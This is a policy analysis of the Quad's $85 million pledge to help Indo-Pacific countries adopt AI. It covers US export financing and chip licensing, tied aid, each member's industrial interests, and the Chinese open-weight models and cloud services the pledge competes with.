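The Department of Commerce is setting up the National SI Center, which officials described as the "primary national gateway" for American AI exports (International Trade Administration, *National SI Center*, 2026). But most of the money has to come from elsewhere. Many agencies help promote exports, including the Army Corps of Engineers, according to a guide from the Climate Leadership Council (2025), a policy group. Four agencies matter most for an AI sale in the Indo-Pacific.

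| Agency | What it can offer | Must the money support American suppliers? |
|---|---|---|
| Export-Import Bank (EXIM) | Loans to foreign buyers, loan guarantees and insurance | Yes, because its job is to finance American exports |
| International Development Finance Corporation (DFC) | Loans, guarantees, investment in companies and insurance against political risk | Not as a general rule |
| US Trade and Development Agency (USTDA) | Grants for feasibility studies and pilot projects | The recipient normally has to hire an American firm |
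| State Department | Grants for training and advice | It depends on the programme, but AI-ACES, its scheme for South Asia, requires American AI |

Each agency applies its own rules even when the Department of Commerce has approved a package. EXIM, for example, considers how much of the product comes from the United States. In 2020, it lowered the share needed for full support to 51 percent in AI and some other industries where it was trying to compete with China.

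Suppose a group of state hospitals in Indonesia wants to use AI to read X-rays. USTDA could pay an American firm to study what the hospitals need. A consortium from the menu could then offer a system, and EXIM could guarantee the bank loan to buy it. Someone would also have to train the radiographers. A Quad grant could pay for the study or the training, and either would make an American sale more likely, even if the grant agreement never mentioned an American product.

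### Southeast Asian deals and chip licences

On 18 November, the day after the Quad summit, the White House published a list of deals from Trump's trip to the Philippines. It put their total value at more than $17 billion, but $12 billion of this was for Boeing aircraft. The AI deals below are from Stan (2026), *‘Whoever wins SI wins’*.

| Country | Deal | Stage |
|---|---|---|
| Philippines | American technology for a sovereign cloud, through the exports programme | The two governments agreed to work together |
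| Philippines | AI support for defence missions, $37 million | The defence department announced a contract |
| Philippines | A defence cloud that can run AI, $63 million | The defence department committed to the project |
| Malaysia | A sovereign cloud for the government | The two leaders announced that an American consortium would build it |
| Brunei | A data centre with American suppliers, nearly $1 billion | Brunei's network company intends to award the contract |

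A sovereign cloud is one that a government controls, usually on machines in its own country. The White House did not name the consortium that will build Malaysia's sovereign cloud, so outsiders can't tell whether the first 33 selections have led to any of these deals. Malaysia's talks could also have started long before November.

The two Philippine defence projects total $100 million, more than the minimum the Quad has promised for AI in the whole region. Sales of chips can be far larger. In November the United States also agreed to allow exports of "tens of billions of dollars" of advanced chips to Qatar, according to the U.S. Department of Commerce's *Commerce Department Announces SI Partnership Deal with Qatar* (2026). The Quad's $85 million is less than half of one percent of that. It is too small to matter much to Nvidia's sales, but it could influence which supplier a ministry chooses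 first.

The Department of Commerce also issued a rule requiring licences for AI chip sales to five more countries on the day it announced the 33 consortia, according to Johnson's *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* (2026). Data centre operators in Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand and Indonesia will need licences to buy advanced American chips, according to *Trump pushes AI with Quad leaders amid China rivalry*. The licences are meant to keep the chips from helping China.

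The restriction could make the exports programme more attractive. A Malaysian operator that buys from one of the approved consortia may get its licence sooner, because the department gives those applications priority. The restriction could also delay a Quad project. If Australia wanted to pay for new AI servers in an Indonesian data centre, the operator might have to wait for a US licence, even though no American money was involved. A donor could avoid the delay by renting time on chips the operator already has.

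### Pax Silica and the San Francisco Declaration

The US State Department launched Pax Silica, a coalition of countries, in December 2025. Its members want to depend less on China for the minerals, factories and equipment behind AI, and to warn each other about weak points in supply. Japan and Australia joined at the launch, and India joined in February 2026. The coalition gives its members political backing for joint projects, but it has no common budget or binding rules on what they buy.

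The State Department has continued to add to the Pax Silica coalition. *US expands Pax Silica consortium's AI footprint* (Combs, 2026) reports that the department announced new initiatives in June to expand the coalition's work on AI. *US Aims to Boost Trade of AI-Related Goods With Allies* (PYMNTS, 2026) reports that it started a scheme in August to speed up trade in AI-related goods between allies. The scheme could help Japanese makers of chip materials as much as American companies.

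The four Quad members signed the San Francisco Declaration on 15 November. It came out of a meeting of Pax Silica's founders, and the other signatories were Israel, South Korea, Qatar, Singapore, the United Arab Emirates and the United Kingdom. According to The Hitavada, which relied on a State Department press release, all ten agreed that economic security is fundamental to national security. They also promised to work together to protect the sensitive technologies and critical infrastructure they identify with their shared framework.

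Sensitive technologies include software, materials, components and manufacturing knowledge. The signatories are particularly worried about a hostile country stealing or illegally acquiring technology that would give it a military advantage or let it put economic pressure on others. For example, if Japan told the other members that somebody had tried to smuggle out a chipmaking machine, the declaration would give them a reason to check their own exporters.

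None of this commits India to buying an American model or giving one to Nepal. The declaration is mostly meant to keep technology away from rivals, while the Quad pledge is meant to get it to people who don't have it. The two could conflict if the Accelerator put advanced chips in a country that the other signatories considered careless about security. Singapore is the only ASEAN member that signed the declaration, and no Pacific island country did.

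### Does the Quad money serve American exports?

People who think the pledge is really a subsidy for American companies can point to the ministers' praise for Pax Silica in the same release as the pledge, as Jha reported. They can also point to how American officials describe their own programme. William Kimmitt, who runs the International Trade Administration, wants the world's next AI infrastructure to use "American technology, standards, and values". Trump used similar language in Manila when he called for nations "that share our values" to dominate AI, as Open Magazine reported.

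Some of this evidence is stronger than the rest. The reference to Pax Silica is weak evidence because Japan, India and Australia joined that coalition partly to sell their own minerals, materials and engineering. The ministers are not reported to have mentioned the American AI Exports Program. Trump's remark is also less nationalistic than it first sounds. He spoke of "nations", with the leaders of three other countries beside him, whereas his executive order refers to "our" dominance. Supplying a Japanese model to a Fijian hospital would be consistent with what he said in Manila but would do little to advance the order's aims.

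The existing American aid programmes are better evidence. If the United States meets its share of the $85 million with programmes like AI-ACES, that share will promote American products whatever the other three countries do. The US share would have to be at least $43 million, just over half of the pledged minimum, for this to be true of most of the pledge. No donor's share is public, so nobody outside the four governments can tell whether the US share is that large.

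Palau's mobile network, however, shows that a Quad project can use American money without buying mainly American equipment. The United States helped to pay for the network, yet its largest supplier was Nokia. But no American company could have supplied the whole radio network, whereas several could supply nearly everything for an AI project. Officials who accepted Nokia because they had little choice might be less willing to accept a French AI model.

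### What tied aid is and how to recognise it

Tied aid is aid that the recipient must spend on goods or services from the donor country or a restricted group of countries. If Japan gives Vanuatu money for servers, the aid is tied if only Japanese companies can bid, but not if companies from almost anywhere can bid and a Japanese one wins. Excluding only Chinese suppliers would probably not count as tying, since companies from most of the world could still bid.

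Tying usually costs the recipient money. The OECD's long-standing estimate is that it raises the price of a project by 15 to 30 percent, because fewer companies compete. On that basis, $85 million of fully tied aid would buy what $65 million to $74 million could buy on the open market:

- $85 million ÷ 1.15 = about $74 million
- $85 million ÷ 1.30 = about $65 million

The estimate dates from the early 1990s and mostly covered ordinary goods such as vehicles and machinery. The cost might be lower for AI if a ministry would have chosen an American model anyway, but much higher if it could have used a free open-weight model and instead got a subscription it had to renew.

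US law restricts how some of the money can be spent. Under the Foreign Assistance Act, US agencies can normally use aid funds only for purchases from the United States, the recipient country or other developing countries, though officials can make exceptions. The OECD calls such aid "partially untied". An Indonesian company could therefore supply a clinic in Jakarta, but buying Japanese servers might require an exception. The law does not cover money from Japan, Australia or India. It also may not have covered the US funds for Palau, which came from outside the ordinary foreign aid budget.

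Finding out whether the Quad's AI money is tied would require reading the tenders and grant agreements. The most useful details are which companies can bid, where the goods must come from, and whether the buyer has specified a brand. The United States, Japan and Australia also report to the OECD whether each aid project is tied, but those figures come out long after the contracts, and the OECD's main recommendation against tying doesn't cover free-standing technical assistance.

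Some tying is informal. A tender might be open to companies from any country but require approval under FedRAMP, the US government's security scheme for cloud services. Most companies with that approval are American, so few others could compete. Training can have a similar effect. Officials in Sri Lanka who spend a week learning to use Microsoft's cloud will probably find it easier to buy it the following year. A single contract would be weak evidence of tying, as Microsoft may have been the best choice. But if American companies won almost every contract across ten countries, including the contracts Japan and Australia paid for, the pattern would be hard to explain by quality alone.

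### What India wants

India is trying to build its own AI industry with American chips. In March 2024 its government approved the IndiaAI Mission, with a budget of about $1.25 billion over five years, nearly 15 times the Quad pledge. The mission rents out tens of thousands of AI chips to Indian researchers and companies for less than a dollar an hour. American companies designed almost all of these chips. The government has also paid for Indian companies to train models for Indian languages, starting with Sarvam AI in April 2025.

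India welcomes American data centres as long as they are within its borders. In October 2025 Google said it would invest $15 billion in an AI centre in Visakhapatnam, and in February 2026 the Indian government proposed a tax holiday until 2047 for foreign companies that serve cloud customers worldwide from Indian data centres. India gets jobs and computing power, while the American companies get customers.

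The conflict is more likely to arise in other countries. India likes to offer its neighbours digital systems that they can run themselves. The Philippines, for instance, built its national identity system on MOSIP, free software from an institute in Bangalore. India might reasonably want the Accelerator to help Nepal adapt an Indian translation model, and would gain little from helping an American company sell one there. India's big IT firms might disagree, because they earn a lot from installing other companies' software and could be local partners on American packages.

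Indian aid is often tied as well. When India's Export-Import Bank lends to foreign governments under its lines of credit, the borrower normally has to buy at least 75 percent of the goods and services from India. India therefore cannot easily object to tied aid in principle, though it can still object to paying for another country's exports.

### What Japan and Australia want

Japan has put far more money into its own industry. In November 2024 its government announced more than 10 trillion yen, about $65 billion, in support for chips and AI up to the 2030 financial year. Part of this goes to Rapidus, a new company that hopes to mass-produce advanced chips in Hokkaido from 2027. A separate scheme pays for computing time so that Japanese developers can train their own models. Companies such as NTT and Preferred Networks already sell models that work well in Japanese.

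Japan also has a large stake in American AI. SoftBank, a Japanese investment group, is one of OpenAI's biggest shareholders, and Japanese companies supply materials and machines to the factories that make Nvidia's chips. More American exports would help SoftBank and these suppliers. But NEC and Fujitsu would rather Japan's aid budget paid for Japanese servers and engineers, as it often does. The main contractor on a Japanese aid grant is usually a Japanese company, and some of Japan's cheapest loans require borrowers to buy from Japanese companies.

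The American AI Exports Program limits the help such companies can get. The International Trade Administration can approve a package in which a foreign "National Champion" is the main hardware supplier or provides the model, but only for sale in that company's own country. A consortium with mostly Japanese hardware could therefore get American help to sell in Japan but not in Fiji, where the Quad money is supposed to go. Model developers can partly avoid this restriction, because an American company can adapt and support a foreign open-weight model. Japanese or Indian developers could have their work included in a package this way, though the American company would presumably keep most of the revenue.

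Australia has less to protect because it has no leading AI developer or advanced chip factory, and its government is happy to host American data centres. Amazon said in June 2025 that it would spend A$20 billion on data centres there by 2029. Australia mainly wants to sell minerals, support its quantum computing companies, and have its neighbours adopt sensible safety standards. A working American model in a Fijian clinic, for example, would serve Australian interests well.

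Australia might be the Quad member most reluctant to accept a formal requirement to buy American. It untied its aid programme in 2006, partly because officials thought open competition gave better value. Such a requirement would reverse that policy for the benefit of another country's companies.

The four governments will probably let each donor keep its own buying rules. This would protect each donor's industry but leave the recipient to make the products work together. A health ministry could end up with an American model, Japanese servers and staff trained on an Indian system, and it would have to contact three suppliers when the nurse's tool stopped working.

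## Whether the money offers an alternative to Chinese systems

The Quad's $85 million could help some countries use AI they would otherwise go without, but it is much less likely to stop them from using Chinese systems. Chinese companies already offer the region cheap or free models, cloud services and training, and some of their biggest customers also use American technology.

### What China offers, layer by layer

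China's strongest offer is its many open-weight models, the best known of which are Alibaba's Qwen models and those of DeepSeek. Moonshot, a Beijing start-up, promoted its Kimi K3 model at an AI conference in Shanghai in July, according to *As US ups stakes on AI, can China win over the world* (Lim and Wen, 2026).

A ministry that doesn't run such a model on its own server can pay a company to run it, usually by the token, a piece of text a little shorter than a word. The table shows the cost at late 2025 list prices, assuming the nurse dictates 30 notes a day for 250 days a year and each note uses 1,500 input tokens and 500 output tokens. It excludes the cost of turning speech into text.

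| Model | Price per million tokens, input and output | One nurse for a year |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V3.2 | $0.28 and $0.42 | About $5 |
| OpenAI's GPT-5 mini | $0.25 and $2.00 | About $10 |
| OpenAI's GPT-5 | $1.25 and $10.00 | About $52 |

DeepSeek's model was 91 percent cheaper than GPT-5. A clinic would hardly notice the $5 difference between DeepSeek's model and OpenAI's smaller one, but price matters far more to a large company. A bank with 100 million similar documents a year would have paid about $63,000 for DeepSeek's model and $690,000 for GPT-5.

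Alibaba and Huawei also rent out computing power. Alibaba opened its third data centre in Malaysia in July 2025 and announced a second in the Philippines. *Alibaba and Huawei muscle into Singapore's AI market* (Ho, 2026) describes Singapore as a proving ground where the leading Chinese and American AI companies compete. GoTo, an Indonesian ride-hailing and payments company, has moved half its computing infrastructure to Alibaba's cloud, according to Computer Weekly's *AI Singapore taps Alibaba Cloud to power Sea-Lion model*.

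Chips are the weakest part of the Chinese offer. In June 2025 Jeffrey Kessler, an American export control official, told Congress that Huawei could make at most 200,000 AI chips that year and that most or all of them would stay in China. A month earlier, Malaysia's deputy communications minister had said the country would install 3,000 units of Huawei's AI hardware by 2026. Her office soon withdrew the remark, and the trade ministry described the project as private. Working machines are therefore a better measure of Chinese AI hardware in the region than announcements are, and the same applies to the Quad's announcements.

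China has been training foreign officials for some time. In September 2024 its government promised to hold ten AI courses and seminars for developing countries by the end of 2025. Huawei runs its own courses, and in 2020 it set out to train 100,000 Indonesians in digital skills within five years. Such totals usually include everyone who attended, even people who learned about mobile networks but not AI.

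In July 2025 China's premier, Li Qiang, proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization, probably to be based in Shanghai. China wants it to help poorer countries develop AI and to coordinate rules and standards between governments. The organization could offer a health ministry courses and advice, much like the technical assistance the Quad has promised. It would also give China more influence over what counts as a good AI system.

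Li attended a summit with ASEAN in Manila on 15 and 16 November 2026, immediately before the Quad leaders met there. China's Foreign Ministry had listed AI first among the subjects on which China hoped to deepen cooperation (*Foreign Ministry Spokesperson Guo Jiakun's Regular Press Conference on November 11, 2026*, 2026). Two days after the Quad summit, the leaders of APEC, a forum of Pacific Rim economies, adopted a document in Shenzhen that covers emerging technologies and training, according to the ministry. Three of the four Quad members, the United States, Japan and Australia, belong to APEC and so were discussing technology with China in the same week.

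### How much the region uses Chinese AI

Few good figures exist for individual countries, and the best-known numbers are worldwide totals. *用中国开源大模型搭建东南亚政务AI系统靠谱吗？* (硬件档案馆, 2026), a Chinese blogger's argument that Southeast Asian governments should build on Chinese models, cites two of these totals. One comes from Hugging Face, a website where developers share models, and the other from OpenRouter, a marketplace where they pay to use them.

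| Measure | Figure | What it counts |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek's app in India, January 2025 | About 2.5 million installs in 18 days | Phones on which somebody installed the app, even if they opened it only once |
| ChatGPT in India, February 2026 | 100 million weekly users | People who used it in a given week, according to OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman |
| GoTo in Indonesia | Half of its infrastructure on Alibaba's cloud | One company's computing of every kind, including much that is not AI |
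| Chinese models on Hugging Face, spring 2026 | 41 percent of downloads worldwide | Copies of files, including repeated downloads by automated systems |
| Chinese models on OpenRouter, to 1 November 2026 | Ahead of American ones for 27 weeks in a row | Text that passed through one marketplace, mostly from software developers |

The two Indian figures come from different years and count different things, so dividing one by the other would be wrong. But they suggest that there was still a large market for American products despite a burst of interest in DeepSeek.

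The worldwide figures probably overstate Chinese companies' share of everyday use, because neither includes people who use ChatGPT on their phones. But a company can download a Qwen model once and use it to serve a million customers, which would make the Hugging Face figure too low. The Quad would need to know what health ministries in the Indo-Pacific use, which none of these figures measure.

### AI Singapore's use of Qwen

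The SEA-LION models are the best-documented case of a government-backed programme in the region choosing a Chinese model. AI Singapore trained the first version from scratch in 2023. Carnegie Endowment's *Speaking in Code* (2025) notes that Alibaba's research arm released its own model for Southeast Asian languages within days, so the two began as something like competitors. AI Singapore then started building on other developers' open-weight models, including Meta's Llama and Google's Gemma, at a much lower cost.

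The Qwen version of November 2025 started from the model Qwen3-32B. According to Alibaba Cloud's *Alibaba's Qwen Powers AI Singapore's latest LLM to Strengthen Multilingual Performance* (2025), Alibaba supplied the model and technical help, while AI Singapore prepared the regional data and tested the results. Qwen suited the job because Alibaba had trained it on 36 trillion tokens of text in 119 languages and dialects. The partners then trained it on more than 100 billion further tokens in Southeast Asian languages, or about one for every 360 in the original training, so Alibaba had still chosen most of the text the adapted model learned from.

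Computer Weekly also gives practical reasons for the choice. The model better handles sentences that mix English and a local language, as many Singaporeans and Malaysians do when they speak. It is free to download and can run on an ordinary laptop with 32 gigabytes of memory. Leslie Teo, who heads AI Singapore's work on AI products, said he wanted developers and public institutions to have AI that was "open, affordable, and locally relevant", but did not mention which country the base model came from.

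The Qwen version ranked first among open models with fewer than 200 billion parameters on SEA-HELM, a set of tests in seven languages spoken in Southeast Asia. AI Singapore developed SEA-HELM itself, so a ministry should still try the model on its own documents. The tests also do not cover Khmer, Lao or any Pacific language.

At about the same time as it switched to Alibaba's Qwen, AI Singapore released another version of its model based on Google's Gemma 3. Some reports, such as TechNode's *Singapore's national AI program drops Meta model and switches to Alibaba's Qwen* (2025), nevertheless made the switch sound like a defection. According to Google DeepMind's *AI Singapore*, the team chose Gemma because it could handle images and needed no changes to the way it splits up text in regional languages. The Gemma version ranked fourth of 55 models on the same tests and first for Tamil and Filipino.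 A hospital in Manila might therefore have done better with the American base model, and one in Jakarta with the Chinese one.

AI Singapore deliberately builds SEA-LION on models from several developers. Mark Pereira, its head of partnerships for AI products, called this a "multi-architectural strategy" in an interview for *What Singapore's SEA-LION teaches us about the makings of local-language AI* (Thian). By early 2026 there were versions built on Llama, Gemma, Qwen and Apertus, a Swiss model. Version 4.5, released in May, again used both Qwen and Gemma, according to team member Montalan (2026). If Alibaba or Google stopped publishing its models, AI Singapore could continue with the others.

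The new Qwen version has drawbacks for a clinic. AI Singapore's *Qwen-SEA-LION-v4.5-27B-IT* says the model has not been aligned for safety or tested against prompts meant to trick it. The model needed about 51 gigabytes of GPU memory in the developers' speed tests, so a clinic would have to rent an H100 for about $24,000 a year or use a compressed version. AI Singapore also publishes a separate model, SEA-Guard, that screens for harmful content in regional languages. Somebody still has to connect the two models and check that they work, and a Quad grant could sensibly pay for that.

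### The argument that the pledge gives countries an alternative

The claim that the Quad's money offers an alternative to Chinese AI depends on four premises:

1. Cost or a lack of skills keeps countries from using AI from Quad suppliers.
2. The Quad's money would change that.
3. Without it, these countries would choose Chinese systems.
4. Choosing one side's AI means not using the other's.

All four conditions have to be true of the same country. If a ministry would never have bought Chinese AI, for example, the Quad could still help it a lot but would not be offering an alternative to China.

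### Cost and skills

Cost is a small obstacle for individuals, because the main American assistants have free versions, but it matters more to companies. CNA's *China's cheaper AI tokens a double-edged sword for Asian businesses* (2026) describes low-cost Chinese models as attractive to firms across Asia, though experts warned that price was only part of the decision. 硬件档案馆 quotes Justin Summerville of OpenRouter as saying that Chinese open models are priced 60 to 90 percent below the leading foreign ones, consistent with the price gap between DeepSeek and GPT-5 in 2025.

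A lack of skills is harder to measure. *Los modelos de código abierto ganan terreno en Asia-Pacífico* (2026), an article from a Chinese state news site, cites a McKinsey survey in which 46 percent of Southeast Asian companies had moved beyond AI pilot projects, compared with 35 percent worldwide. These firms do not seem to be waiting for foreign aid. But such surveys tend to reach larger companies, whose position is very different from that of a district clinic in Vanuatu.

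Even Singapore is short of people who understand both AI and their own profession. According to Tan (2025), in *Opening Remarks by SMS Tan Kiat How At SEA-LION Summit 2025*, its government is having technology suppliers include staff training with the AI products they sell to companies. If Singapore needs to do this, smaller and poorer countries almost certainly do too. So this premise is probably true of many public bodies, and a lack of skills is probably a bigger problem for them than the price of a model.

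Language is a separate obstacle. A subscription is of little use to the nurse if the model does not work in Bislama, Vanuatu's most widely spoken language, and a training course will not fix that.

### What the money would change

Companies and governments in Asia and the Pacific spent $121.5 billion on AI in 2025, according to an estimate by the research firm IDC that the same Chinese article quotes. The Quad's $85 million equals about six hours of that spending, which is too little to have much effect on prices or market shares across the region.

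The money could do more in places the market neglects. Tan said Singapore's programme for SEA-LION and a second national model has a budget of S$70 million (about US$54 million). The Quad's pledge could pay for about one and a half programmes of that size. A Pacific version would probably cost less, since its developers could start from an existing model and copy AI Singapore's methods. The hard part would be finding enough recordings and text in languages with only a few thousand speakers.

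Delays could undo some of the benefit. The Quad took more than two years to get money to researchers in its farming programme. In half that time, AI Singapore released two versions of SEA-LION based on successive Qwen models. A ministry that wants AI in 2027 may well have a free Chinese or American model running before the Accelerator chooses its first project.

### What countries would choose otherwise

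Some likely recipients would probably avoid Chinese systems anyway. The Philippines has a long territorial dispute with China and has agreed to use American technology for its sovereign cloud. Palau has long recognised Taiwan, so it has no diplomatic relations with China. The Quad improved Palau's mobile service by helping to replace its network, but a Chinese company was never likely to win the contract.

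Solomon Islands is a better example for supporters of the pledge. In 2022 it agreed to borrow about $66 million from China for 161 mobile towers built by Huawei. That loan, to a country of fewer than a million people, is more than three quarters of what the Quad has promised for AI in the whole region. Papua New Guinea's government also borrowed about $53 million from China for a national data centre, which Huawei built. Both governments might consider Chinese AI from a company they already know.

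The Papua New Guinea project turned out badly. A 2020 report funded by Australia found serious security flaws in the data centre, and the government had not set aside enough money to run it. Australia had its own interest in that finding about security, but donated equipment of any origin often lacks money for running costs. A Quad server could also turn out badly if nobody paid for its upkeep after the grant ended.

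In many other places the likely alternative is no AI at all, and the nurse would go on writing her notes by hand. The Quad's money would then be ordinary aid, best judged by whether she saves time and makes fewer mistakes.

### Using both

The idea that countries must pick one side is the weakest of the four premises. AI Singapore uses Chinese, American and Swiss models. GoTo keeps half of its infrastructure on Alibaba's cloud but also helped create Sahabat-AI, a family of Indonesian models whose first versions were based on Google's Gemma and Meta's Llama. Solomon Islands sends traffic from its Huawei towers through an undersea cable that Australia largely paid for. Vietnam built its 5G networks mostly with equipment from Ericsson and Nokia, but in 2025 its operators gave smaller contracts to the Chinese companies Huawei and ZTE.

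How much choosing one supplier rules out another depends on whether the buyer is choosing a model, a cloud company or chips. A developer can often replace one model with another in a few days, though testing the new one takes longer. Changing cloud company takes months because staff have to move the data and rewrite programs that rely on the old company's services. Chips are the hardest to switch because most AI software was written for Nvidia's processors and needs extra work to run well on Huawei's.

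American policy can also force a choice over hardware. The Emirati AI company G42 agreed to remove Huawei equipment before Microsoft invested $1.5 billion in it in April 2024. An Indonesian data centre that wanted licences for advanced American chips might have to make similar promises. So a Quad grant for servers could keep out Chinese hardware for years, while a grant for subscriptions would probably leave the ministry free to try Qwen.

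Together, the premises are most convincing for a small public body that lacks technical staff and is about to accept Chinese hardware, and least convincing for a Singaporean software company such as ReN3. *Los modelos de código abierto ganan terreno en Asia-Pacífico* reports that ReN3 uses Qwen in AI agents for banks, law firms and hospitals. A company like that can afford American models and has people who could install them, so paying for a training course would not persuade it to switch.

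### What governments in the region want

Southeast Asian governments mostly say they want affordable AI that works in their languages and does not make them rely on one foreign power. Tan described Singapore's SEA-LION as a base model that understands the region, and said it was not designed to compete with the world's most advanced models. He wanted people from different countries to build things with it together, and in 2025 more than 200 teams registered for a competition to do this. Pereira told Thian that SEA-LION has helped migrant workers in Thailand understand the law and settle disputes.

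The political scientist Zenobia Chan similarly argues in The Straits Times' *For South-east Asia, the AI race is about access, not supremacy* (2026) that South-east Asia cares less about who builds the most capable model than about whether AI is locally relevant, "continuously available and politically accessible". Neither American nor Chinese suppliers can guarantee continuous supply, because either government can interfere. A country that can switch between several open-weight models is better protected.

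Eco-Business' *Southeast Asia and AI adoption* compares this search for autonomy to the region's Cold War strategies and questions whether it can succeed. The doubt is reasonable, because a "national" model that is built on Qwen and runs on Nvidia chips still depends on both China and the United States.

Some leaders have objected to having to choose between Chinese systems and the alternatives. In 2024 Malaysia's prime minister, Anwar Ibrahim, asked why he should be tied to one interest and complained of "China-phobia" in the West. His government has since accepted an American consortium for its sovereign cloud, and Alibaba still runs data centres in the country.

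Pacific governments have said less about AI. In August 2023 their digital ministers met in Port Moresby and issued the Lagatoi Declaration, which made digital skills, security and regional cooperation priorities. Papua New Guinea and Solomon Islands both describe themselves as friends to all and enemies to none. Pacific leaders regard climate change as the greatest threat to their people, so an AI project that improved cyclone warnings would probably interest them more than one presented as a way to compete with China.

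### China's response to Atlanta and Manila

After the Atlanta meeting, Liu Chang, a spokesperson for China's embassy in Washington, said that Beijing opposed "forming exclusive groupings or engaging in bloc confrontation", according to SCMP's *Quad not 'anti-China', says Rubio* (2026). Liu's quoted remarks were not about the AI money.

The Chinese foreign ministry's published transcripts for the day of the Manila summit and the day after contain no question about the Quad. On 17 November the ministry reported that its spokesperson, Guo Jiakun, had called the new American licence rule for chips in Southeast Asia "typical economic coercion" and promised that China would protect its interests. The next day Guo told reporters that President Xi Jinping had called for deeper cooperation on AI in a speech to business leaders, according to the ministry. The licence rule affects billions of dollars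 of chips, so it is presumably more urgent for China than $85 million of aid.

Chinese state media were much sharper. The Global Times editorial *"The Quad is not an anti-China coalition"* (2026) offered to take Rubio at his word but said the newspaper would judge the Quad by its actions. It argued that the Quad would be a tool of containment if its members used supply chain security as a pretext for excluding Chinese industry. By this standard, a Quad AI fund would be acceptable only if it did not ban Chinese models.

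Scholars interviewed for *Quad's economic coercion claims slammed for double standards* (Deng and Chu, 2026), also in Global Times, accused Washington of hypocrisy. Chen Hong of East China Normal University said the United States calls its own export controls security measures but calls China's controls economic coercion. Xin Qiang of Fudan University said Washington subsidises its chip industry while complaining about China's industrial policy. They have a point about American practice, but China's limits on mineral exports may still harm the countries that depend on those minerals.

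### Why the Quad did not name China

*Quad leaders flag 'economic coercion', oppose unilateral actions undermining peace* (Mukherjee and Mehta, 2026) reports that the leaders repeated the ministers' complaint about economic coercion in Manila. Neither statement names China in that passage. Jacob connected the wording in Atlanta to Beijing's dominance of critical supply chains, and Rubio came close to confirming this when he said the behaviour the Quad objected to was "coming repetitively from one country".

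Observers disagree about why the governments were so careful. Chen thinks Washington has to accommodate members with different interests, since India values its independence and Australia wants to protect its recently improved trade with China. Chen also argued that China "should not become the unnamed central subject of every meeting".

The timing may have mattered too, because Trump was about to see Xi in Shenzhen. Edgard Kagan, a former US ambassador to Malaysia, told SCMP that holding the Quad summit first was more a way for Washington to strengthen its position before the talks than a signal to Beijing. But Sameer Lalwani of the Carnegie Endowment called the meeting a "powerful reminder" that the United States still gives the Quad priority in competing with China, according to *Trump pushes AI with Quad leaders amid China rivalry*.

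Rajeswari Pillai Rajagopalan of the Australian Strategic Policy Institute considers the Quad not naming China less important than what the group does. Business Standard's *Quad taking Indo-Pacific security more seriously now, say analysts* (2026) reported that she welcomed its progress in tracking Chinese activity at sea "even if we do not explicitly name China". Ken Moriyasu of the Hudson Institute, an American think tank, was more sceptical in the same article, advising India not to read too much into any Quad statement because it represents the State Department and "certainly not the Pentagon".

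Not naming China also lets a minister in Dhaka or Honiara accept a Quad AI grant without endorsing criticism of a major lender. That advantage would disappear if the grant came through an American programme like AI-ACES, whose published aims include countering Chinese influence.
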